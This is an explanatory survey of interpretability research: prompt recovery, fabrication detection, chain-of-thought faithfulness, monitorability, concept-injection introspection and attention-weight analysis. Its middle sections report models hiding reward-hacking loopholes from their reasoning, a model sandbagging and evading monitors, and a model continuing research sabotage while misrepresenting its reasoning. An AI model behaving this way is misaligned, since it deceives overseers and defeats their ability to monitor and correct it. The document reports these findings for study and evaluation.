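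Combined with injectivity, this means the exact probabilities for a single next token could identify the entire prompt, including hidden instructions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the injectivity result to output probabilities, though finite precision can make different prompts indistinguishable.

The text of an answer reveals much less than the probabilities behind it. At temperature 0, the shop's chatbot writes "Yes" whether the probability of that word is 0.51 or 0.99. If the shop changed its hidden return period from 30 days to 35, the probabilities might change while the answer stayed the same. Someone who could see the probabilities would notice the change but might not know what caused it.

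Researchers have used next-token probabilities to recover prompts without seeing any activations. Nikolaou and colleagues report that Morris and colleagues trained a separate model to do this. Nazir and colleagues later used log-probabilities from several steps and recovered more prompts exactly. Neither method guarantees a correct result.

### Can a reader tell knowledge from fabrication?

Even a reader who knows the whole prompt may not be able to tell whether an answer has any basis in fact. In a March 2026 preprint, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand claim to prove that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications.

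Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and in world B neither the study nor the researcher does. The first theorem has three premises:

1. The probabilities of the model's answers depend only on the question.
2. The question has an answer in world A and none in world B.
3. An honest model gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in world A, and declines to answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in world B.

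The model has the same probabilities in both worlds by the first premise, so if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would have to answer with probability 0.9 and decline with probability 0.9. These add up to 1.8, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5.

The arithmetic is correct, but the first premise is false for most questions, because training makes the weights depend on the world. If the study existed, other papers would probably cite it, some of them would be in the training data, and training would produce different weights. The model would then differ between the two worlds and could answer the same question differently. The premise holds only when the training data would be the same in both worlds, as with a private fact or an event after training ended. For those questions, the theorem shows only that a model can't answer correctly without any information.

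The third premise requires more than honesty. A model with no information about Dr. Yamamoto should decline to answer in both worlds, and most people would call that honest. But the model fails Mason and Anand's definition in world A, because they require a correct answer wherever one exists.

This theorem also has no supervisor. The second theorem does, and its model can look up documents as well as use the question. The supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking, and if an answer would need more checking than that, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. Mason and Anand assume that some fabricated answer would exceed this limit in both worlds, so the supervisor sees the same thing and gives the same reward in both. They also assume that training changes the model only according to what the supervisor sees. Training therefore can't teach the model to give this answer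 in world A and decline in world B.

Mason and Anand confirmed the derivation with Lean, a program that checks proofs. They acknowledge that this shows the conclusion follows from the assumptions, not that the assumptions describe real systems. The assumption about training is the weakest. The model would find different documents in the two worlds, and those documents affect how a reward changes its weights. A model can also learn from other questions. If a supervisor rewards it for declining when a search finds nothing, on questions that are easy to check, it may do the same on questions that are hard to check. Mason and Anand say they are concerned with supervision after deployment and not with retraining for honesty, but that restriction is strange because their theorem is about learning.

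They correctly add that more judges don't help if each sees only the previous judge's verdict. They also note that this doesn't apply to a second judge who reads the original answer or looks up its source.

A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. If a true answer and a fabrication would read exactly the same, the reader has to check the answer against something other than the text. How often the two would read the same is an empirical question.

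### Stated confidence and token entropy

Mason and Anand asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models expressed more confidence in the wrong answer in roughly two-thirds of such pairs.

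This result is striking, but the preprint doesn't describe the procedure or the number of answers behind it. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that text can't reveal fabrication. If text carried no information about fabrication, the AUC would be 0.5, but an observer who knew that the scores were inverted could reverse them and get an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72. The scores don't have to be inverted, since Damani and colleagues' training method brought stated confidence close to actual accuracy on one set of questions.

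Mason and Anand instead use the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token, averaged over the answer. They put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had known answers, and the rest were about invented people, events and citations, or about things nobody could know. Across all 800 answers, entropy had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length and at most 0.70 for any combination of text features.

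According to the preprint's appendix, however, the 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable *questions*. If a model correctly declined to describe an invented treaty, its answer still counted among the unanswerable cases. The figure is therefore not comparable with the AUC for stated confidence.

A second test is closer to what an operator would want to know. Without checking, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable, leaving 24.2 errors per 100. Mason and Anand then used different signals to choose which answers to check. The table shows how many errors they found with each signal, calculated from the accuracies they report. The column for random choice shows the number expected on average.

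| Answers checked per 100 | Random choice | Length | Entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 16.0 |

Entropy helps, but an operator who checked 30 answers in 100 would still miss about 10 of the 24 errors. In a separate test of five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, Mason and Anand estimated entropy from the five most probable tokens and got AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88.

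Entropy, which Mason and Anand present as a way around their first theorem, can help only where training has given the model different probabilities for real and invented things. In those cases, the first premise fails. If a model's probabilities depended only on the question, its entropy would too, and it would be the same whether or not Dr. Yamamoto's study existed.

The preprint also argues that entropy is harder to fake than text, because ordinary training can't change it without affecting correctness. It leaves open whether training aimed specifically at entropy could do so. Even without such training, a low value is ambiguous, because "I don't know" can have an entropy as low as a correct fact. Two of the preprint's figure captions also conflict. One describes plausible fabrications as having high entropy, and the other describes fabricated answers as having lower entropy than factual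 ones.

Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations, with fabricated ones having lower entropy than real ones. A model can produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" with low entropy because the format is predictable, while the details of a real reference involve more uncertainty. An operator who checked the answers with the highest entropy would therefore check real citations first. Mason and Anand instead looked up whether the cited sources existed, which needs no access to the model. With this lookup added, they found 1.6 more errors per 100 answers at the largest budget and 0.6 fewer at the smallest.

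## Whether a model's account of its reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and any chatbot will explain an answer afterwards if asked, so an observer who sees only text can also get the model's stated reasons. Both texts are claims about what caused the answer, but the model produces them like any other text, and nothing in that process checks them against the computation they describe.

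An explanation that a model gives after answering is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer than a chain of thought is. When the shop's customer asks why the kettle qualifies for a refund, the model runs new forward passes over a conversation that already contains its answer, "Yes". The stored keys and values may carry traces of the earlier computation, but the model can write a plausible reason without using them, and so could a different model that had read the same conversation. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes. Researchers test whether it is by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes.

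### Editing the reasoning

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes: "The kettle arrived 40 days ago. The limit is 30 days. So the customer can't return it." A researcher can change 40 to 20 in this text and let the model continue. If the model still answers "No", its answer didn't depend on the number in the chain of thought.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

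An unchanged answer after the edit doesn't prove that the original reasoning was false, though. A model that can compare 40 with 30 in a single forward pass may get the answer from the prompt whatever the chain of thought contains, and the original steps may still describe that comparison correctly. This could explain part of the trend with size, because larger models can do more in one pass. If the answer changes, the model used the text, but it may also have used something the text leaves out. The hint experiment tests for such omissions.

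### The hint experiment

The experiment plants a cause that the researcher knows about and then looks for it in the reasoning. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The researcher asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and records the answers.
2. The researcher asks the same questions again, adding a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
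3. In 200 cases the model switches to the hinted option. The researcher keeps these cases and discards the rest.
4. In 60 of the 200, the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint. The rate is 30%.

Some of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, because models often give different answers to the same question. The researcher can estimate how many from the switches to options that the hint didn't point to. If $s$ answers switch to the hinted option, $u$ switch to some other option, $a$ chains of thought mention the hint and each question has $n$ options, the corrected rate is

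$$F = \frac{a}{s - u/(n-2)}$$

The $n-2$ leaves out the original answer and the hinted one. If 40 answers switched to the two remaining options, about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer happened by chance, so the rate is 60 out of 180, or 33%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), correcting for chance. They gave the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user, an answer placed in the question's metadata, and a message stating that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting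 it for brevity.

The researchers also trained models in environments with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. This is more worrying than the result for hints, because this is the sort of behaviour a developer would most want to find by reading the chain of thought.

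The rates don't carry over directly to ordinary questions. Researchers can count omissions only for causes they planted, and a person or another model has to judge whether a sentence such as "The professor says C, but let me check" counts as admitting reliance on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes one comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it used only one set of questions and only hints that appeal to a user's opinion. The review also cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness without any planted hint, so the problem isn't just an artefact of the experiment.

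The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of open-weight models with the answers that follow it. A model can mention a hint in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer, so a customer who can't see the reasoning may learn less about what caused the answer than the operator can.

### Why hard tasks need written steps

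The case for reading the chain of thought anyway rests on how a transformer computes. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the larger *Olmo 3* model, which has 64 layers, can perform at most 64 rounds of attention and feed-forward computation before it produces a token. Suppose layer 60 computes an intermediate result that the model needs to start another long calculation. Layer 5 can't access that result, at this position or any later one, because each layer's attention uses only what the same layer received at earlier positions. The result can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it as a token, which then enters the network at the first layer.

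Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a task with enough steps that depend on one another forces the model to use its text as working memory. They call the resulting opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning fragile. A hint such as "the answer is C" is the worst case for someone reading the reasoning, because the model can use it with almost no computation. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that took work to decode (2025). They found that the reasoning nearly always showed the model decoding them.

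This argument supports the limited conclusion that a monitor is more likely to catch a complicated plan than a simple bias. It doesn't show that the written steps have to be in plain English, and it doesn't cover tasks that fit into one forward pass. The number of such tasks grows as models improve.

*Lie to Me* also cites research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors. Developers now usually report monitorability instead of faithfulness.

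### Monitorability in the models of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, which tests whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The leading models did poorly. This was fairly reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request will probably also struggle to leave out evidence that a monitor could use.

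Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trade site Forkast reports from Astra's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) that controllability was 60.9%, up from 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

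A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says Astra can also do much more with no chain of thought, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

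Astra's architecture may contribute. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A 64-layer model that went through all its layers four times could perform 256 rounds of computation per token, and a result from layer 60 could reach layer 5 on the next pass without appearing in the text. That would directly weaken the argument from working memory. *Astra is hard to monitor* cautions that some commentators have read too much into this design, and better training alone could also let a model do more per token.

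Most of the evasion happened when testers instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign of steganography, the hiding of one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reasonable for now, but the number of tasks that need little written reasoning is growing.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depend partly on what the chain of thought reveals, some of that drop could come from worse detection. For example, a monitor whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40% would raise half as many flags for the same behaviour. The flags alone therefore can't establish that Astra behaves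 better, though the improvement may well be real, since OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries.

Anthropic's models have moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card for the next model, Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert capabilities, though Anthropic judged them too weak to invalidate its overall safety argument.

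Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, continue work in which small acts of sabotage against research had already begun. The forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, its outputs were also much more likely than the other models' to misrepresent its reasoning. Without the chain of thought, developers would have missed this discrepancy.

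### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Hint experiments change the prompt, which the model can read. To test whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers have to change the activations directly. Lindsey did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first appeared in 2025).

The first step is to find a vector for a concept, for instance by subtracting the average activation for ordinary text from the average for the same text in capital letters. The researcher then adds this vector to the residual stream while the model processes a question about whether it detects an injected thought:

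$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. In control trials, the researcher asks the same question without adding the vector.

A model can name an injected concept without introspecting. Injecting a vector for "bread" makes words about bread more likely in almost any text, so the model could write one and then infer from its own output that something had happened. Lindsey's main evidence is therefore that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought immediately, before any word in its answer could have revealed the concept. It succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and strength that worked best.

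*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates four measurements. The last column gives invented results for 100 trials of each kind:

| Measurement | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials in which the model reports an injection | 40% |
| False positive rate | Control trials in which the model reports an injection | 1% |
| Introspection rate | Injection trials in which the model reports an injection and names the concept | 25% |
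| Forced identification rate | Injection trials in which the model names the concept after the researcher has begun its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" | 60% |

A detection rate is informative only if it exceeds the false positive rate, because a model that always answered "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%. In the example, if half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 50% to about 98%, while a "no" lowers it only to 38%.

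Detection also varies by concept. When the researchers tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma3-27B, the model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. They chose the layer (37 of 62) and strength that gave the highest introspection rate, so other settings would produce lower figures.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicated Lindsey's findings in a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither model reported an injection in any control trial, but with only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the actual false positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The study also checked whether an injection simply makes a model answer "yes" to anything, by asking questions such as whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. After injections, the models falsely answered "yes" to such questions less often than they reported injected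 thoughts, at least in the layers tested. But they often detected an injection and named the wrong concept, frequently guessing "apple", so they could apparently detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it.

A model may also answer "no" because of how it tends to talk about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. By default, the model reported 0.3% of the injections. Its middle layers contained a clear signal that an injection had occurred, but it weakened in the final layers. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

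The model's guesses about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also improved, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits, so this model had only limited access to the injected content.

The wording of the question clearly matters, which is a problem for using self-reports as evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a stricter version. Its prompt includes the fact that half the trials contain an injection, and instructions to begin the answer with 1 for "no" and 2 for "yes", so a general tendency to write "yes" can't produce the result.

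Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, this would fall far short of explaining its kettle answer. An injection is a large, artificial disturbance, whereas the wrong "Yes" came from ordinary activations. Lindsey also warns that even when a model detects and names the concept, the rest of its description may be made up. To test the model's explanation of its refund answer, a researcher would have to alter the activations that produced the "Yes" and check whether the model's stated reason changed to match.

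## Whether attention shows what the model relied on

If the shop has its model's weights, it can rerun the prompt and save the attention weights from the forward pass that produced "Yes", instead of asking the chatbot why it promised a refund. Attention weights are the easiest internal numbers to read, because each belongs to one token and software can draw them as a heat map over the prompt. But if one head at the last position gives a weight of 0.7 to the "30" in the return policy, that doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the return period.

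That is true only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The head's output must have come mainly from the "30", the answer must have depended on that output, and the activation at "30" must still represent the number 30, although earlier layers have already mixed in information from other words.

### High weights on short vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its attention weight. Suppose a head attends to three tokens:

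| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Token A gets most of the attention but contributes the least. Token B contributes almost six times as much as Token A, though it would look faint on an attention heat map.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the last column directly. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out bias terms, the size of token $j$'s contribution at position $i$ is

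$$\| a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \|$$

where the double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. They tried this norm-based analysis on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Other researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give very large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, and that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. The norms explain why. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most also tended to get the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06.

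Common words also had short vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of BERT's weights therefore does not show that "the" contributes less than "cabinet".

The norm still leaves out direction. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions, the norm-based analysis ranks both highly, but they cancel and the head outputs nothing. A long vector can also point in a direction that makes no difference to the choice between "are" and "is". So the method corrects the account of what goes into one head's output, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the model depends on that output.

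### Attention sinks

In chatbots, the first token plays a role similar to that of BERT's separator. Heads in most trained transformers give a large share of their attention to this token, which usually marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token received 46.7% of the model's attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

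The softmax explains most of this. Suppose a head copies the subject of a sentence to the position before the verb. At most other positions it has nothing useful to copy, and the best output would be a vector of zeros. But the weights have to sum to 1, so they can't all be zero. The head can produce nearly the same result by giving a high weight to a token with a very short value vector, like token A in the table. The first token works well for this because every later position can attend to it.

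Removing a sink can do a lot of damage even though the sink contributes almost nothing. If an observer deletes token A from the example, the softmax divides its 0.7 between the other two tokens. Their weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and their contributions grow from 0.4 and 0.1 to 1.33 and 0.33. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues found this effect when they tried to save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of the oldest tokens. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as they discarded those of the first few tokens, and keeping four of them fixed the problem. An observer who measured importance by deletion would therefore rank the beginning-of-text marker among the most important tokens in the prompt. That ranking is correct in the sense that the model's predictions depend on the marker, but it doesn't explain the answer.

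In 2025, Qiu and colleagues gave heads another way to output nothing. Their method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the gate for head $h$ as

$$g_h(x) = \sigma(x W_h^g)$$

where $W_h^g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate acts after the softmax, so the weights still sum to 1, but a head with nothing to copy can close its gate and no longer needs a sink. As Rizwan and colleagues report, the first token's share in Qiu and colleagues' model fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The model also coped better with texts longer than those in its training. At 128,000 tokens it scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context skills, against 31.7 without the gate. When all heads shared one gate score, the first token kept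 30.1% of the attention, so each head seems to need its own.

Gating removes one source of error in reading attention weights but adds another. If a head gives "keys" a weight of 0.8 but its gate is at 0.02, the heat map shows strong attention to "keys" even though the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Anyone who saves attention weights from a gated model therefore needs to save the gate values too.

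It is unclear how far the result carries over. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about a million parameters each, and gating didn't have its published effect in them. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. So the softmax makes sinks useful, but whether they form also depends on what the model learns to do. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for what it calls trigger-conditional tasks. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their small models are weak evidence about large ones.

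Kimi K3, an open-weight model, uses gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69, like the DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, have no attention weights to record. Mabrok and Zafari point out that Mamba models have none in any layer.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

By the time a late layer attends to "cabinet", the activation there may carry information from "keys". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this with attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input tokens. Rollout averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$, then accounts for the part of the residual stream that stays at its own position by mixing in the identity matrix $I$:

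$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each row of $R$ gives the shares of the input tokens in one final position.

In an example with invented weights, the words are "keys", "cabinet" and "probably". In layer 1, "cabinet" puts 0.8 of its attention on "keys" and 0.2 on itself, while "probably" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "probably" puts 0.9 on "cabinet" and 0.1 on itself. Averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix lowers the weight from "cabinet" to "keys" to 0.4 and the weight from "probably" to "cabinet" to 0.45. So "keys" has a share of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 at "probably", even though "probably" never attended to it directly. The shares of "cabinet" and "probably" are 0.27 and 0.55.

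Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the word with a blank token and recorded the change in the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, and rollout had 0.71. A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass through the pipes. Its correlation was 0.70.

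This was a real improvement, but it was measured on a small model and a task in which one word decides the answer. In that model, the correlation with input gradients, another measure of importance, was 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention. In DistilBERT, a larger model tested on film reviews, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.09.

Rollout fits chatbots even less well. Abnar and Zuidema's model could attend in both directions, whereas each token in a chatbot can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, and each further layer adds to it. With three tokens, and every position spreading its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token's share at the last position is 17% after one layer and 90% after ten. Sinks speed this up. If every position gave the first token 46.7% of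 its attention in every layer, rollout would assign it at least 96% after twelve layers. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this bias and advised correcting for it.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, describe the general problem with a coefficient from the theory of Markov chains:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

$\kappa$ is 1 if two positions draw on entirely different inputs and 0 if all positions have identical shares. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.83 after one layer to 0.10 after ten. When $\kappa$ is small, rollout gives nearly the same list of important tokens for every position, so it can't explain why the model treated one position differently from another. Biccari and colleagues found that $\kappa$ fell with depth in their trained models, which predict a person's age from blood measurements.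 They warn that rows can converge this way even if the model has learned nothing relevant to its task.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so it still has the problem of token A. And it ignores the model's output, so it would give the same scores for "are" and "is". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and tested whether it could find the passage that answers a question. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for *AtMan*'s own method, which changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output.

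### Can different weights give the same answer?

Another way to test attention weights is to change them and see whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace (2019) used this test in *Attention is not Explanation*, which started a dispute that researchers still cite. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, those weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

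Their models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. For film reviews, the attention weights had an average rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with the gradients, at about 0.65 instead of 0.37. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from mixing, as in Abnar and Zuidema's work. Each position also carries information from other words, so the weight on it doesn't apply only to the word at that position.

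Jain and Wallace next replaced the attention weights and kept everything else in the network fixed. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". They found other weights that fell mainly on "was" and gave the same prediction, a score of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They could often find very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. A heat map highlighting "waste" and one highlighting "was" fit the review's prediction equally well, so neither can be taken to show what caused it.

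One exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words are almost enough to determine the diagnosis. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the replaced attention weights. A trained model computes its weights with the same parameters that produce everything else, so replacing them creates a combination that no model would produce. Choosing new weights separately for each review also gives the researcher a lot of freedom, because a typical film review in the data had 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights that could be adjusted to match a single score.

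Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal. This barely mattered on two sets of news articles. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights. Shuffling the weights unsurprisingly does nothing on such tasks, and they dropped both sets.

They then trained entire models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This worked to a considerable extent, though less dramatically than Jain and Wallace's replacements. To find out whether the imitators' weights were as informative as the originals, they passed both to a simple network that sees each word in isolation and has to combine the words in the given proportions. The table shows its F1 scores:

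| Task | Equal weights | Original model's weights | Imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much better guides than the imitator's, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The original model's prediction still may not have depended on those words, because a word can be good evidence for a diagnosis even if the model didn't use it.

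Much of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model relied on. They regard attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". The fact that other weights would have worked matters a lot if an explanation has to be faithful, but not if it only has to be plausible. They agree that their own imitators should make researchers cautious about faithfulness. For the shop, a heat map that highlights "30" may be enough to help an employee find the relevant line of the policy, but an engineer who wants to stop the chatbot from promising refunds needs a faithful explanation.

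*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. Importance scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must put the model only into states it encountered in training. Jain and Wallace's results count against attention under the first condition, while Wiegreffe and Pinter essentially object that the replaced weights violate the second. The definition is useful because it requires both sides to specify which interventions they mean. It is also strict, because the most common tests delete words or switch off attention heads, and models rarely encounter either in training.

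Later papers still disagree. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that training an imitator to repeat even the original model's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention, which makes the original attention look harder to replace than it is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train imitators with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal case against attention contains errors, and that a cleaned-up version of the weights does have a causal role. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

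These results have limited bearing on current chatbots. Jain and Wallace's networks had one set of attention weights per prediction, while the larger *Olmo 3* model has 2,560 heads across 64 layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most studies in the debate used models that classify texts. It instead tests models that generate text, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. The 2019 percentages don't carry over to current chatbots, but the reasons behind them probably apply more strongly, because larger models have more layers in which information is mixed and more heads that offer alternative ways to reach the same answer.

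### Induction heads

Attention is more informative when researchers combine it with experiments on particular heads. The best-known head studied this way is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely to come next.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". This takes two steps in different layers:

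1. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the word before it and copies information into the residual stream there, roughly "this is the name of an aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers look for a position with that information. They find "Sally" and copy the name, which raises its logit.

The order matters because the word "Sally" alone doesn't indicate that it followed "Aunt". An earlier head must add that information at "Sally" before a head at the second "Aunt" can use it.

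To test this account, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the information about aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of the heads in step 2. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is better evidence than any heat map, since it shows that the output depended on these heads attending to "Sally" because of that information.

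They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They think this is probably because a head in a later layer starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore miss what they do, just as deleting a single word can miss what that word does when the text gives the same information twice.

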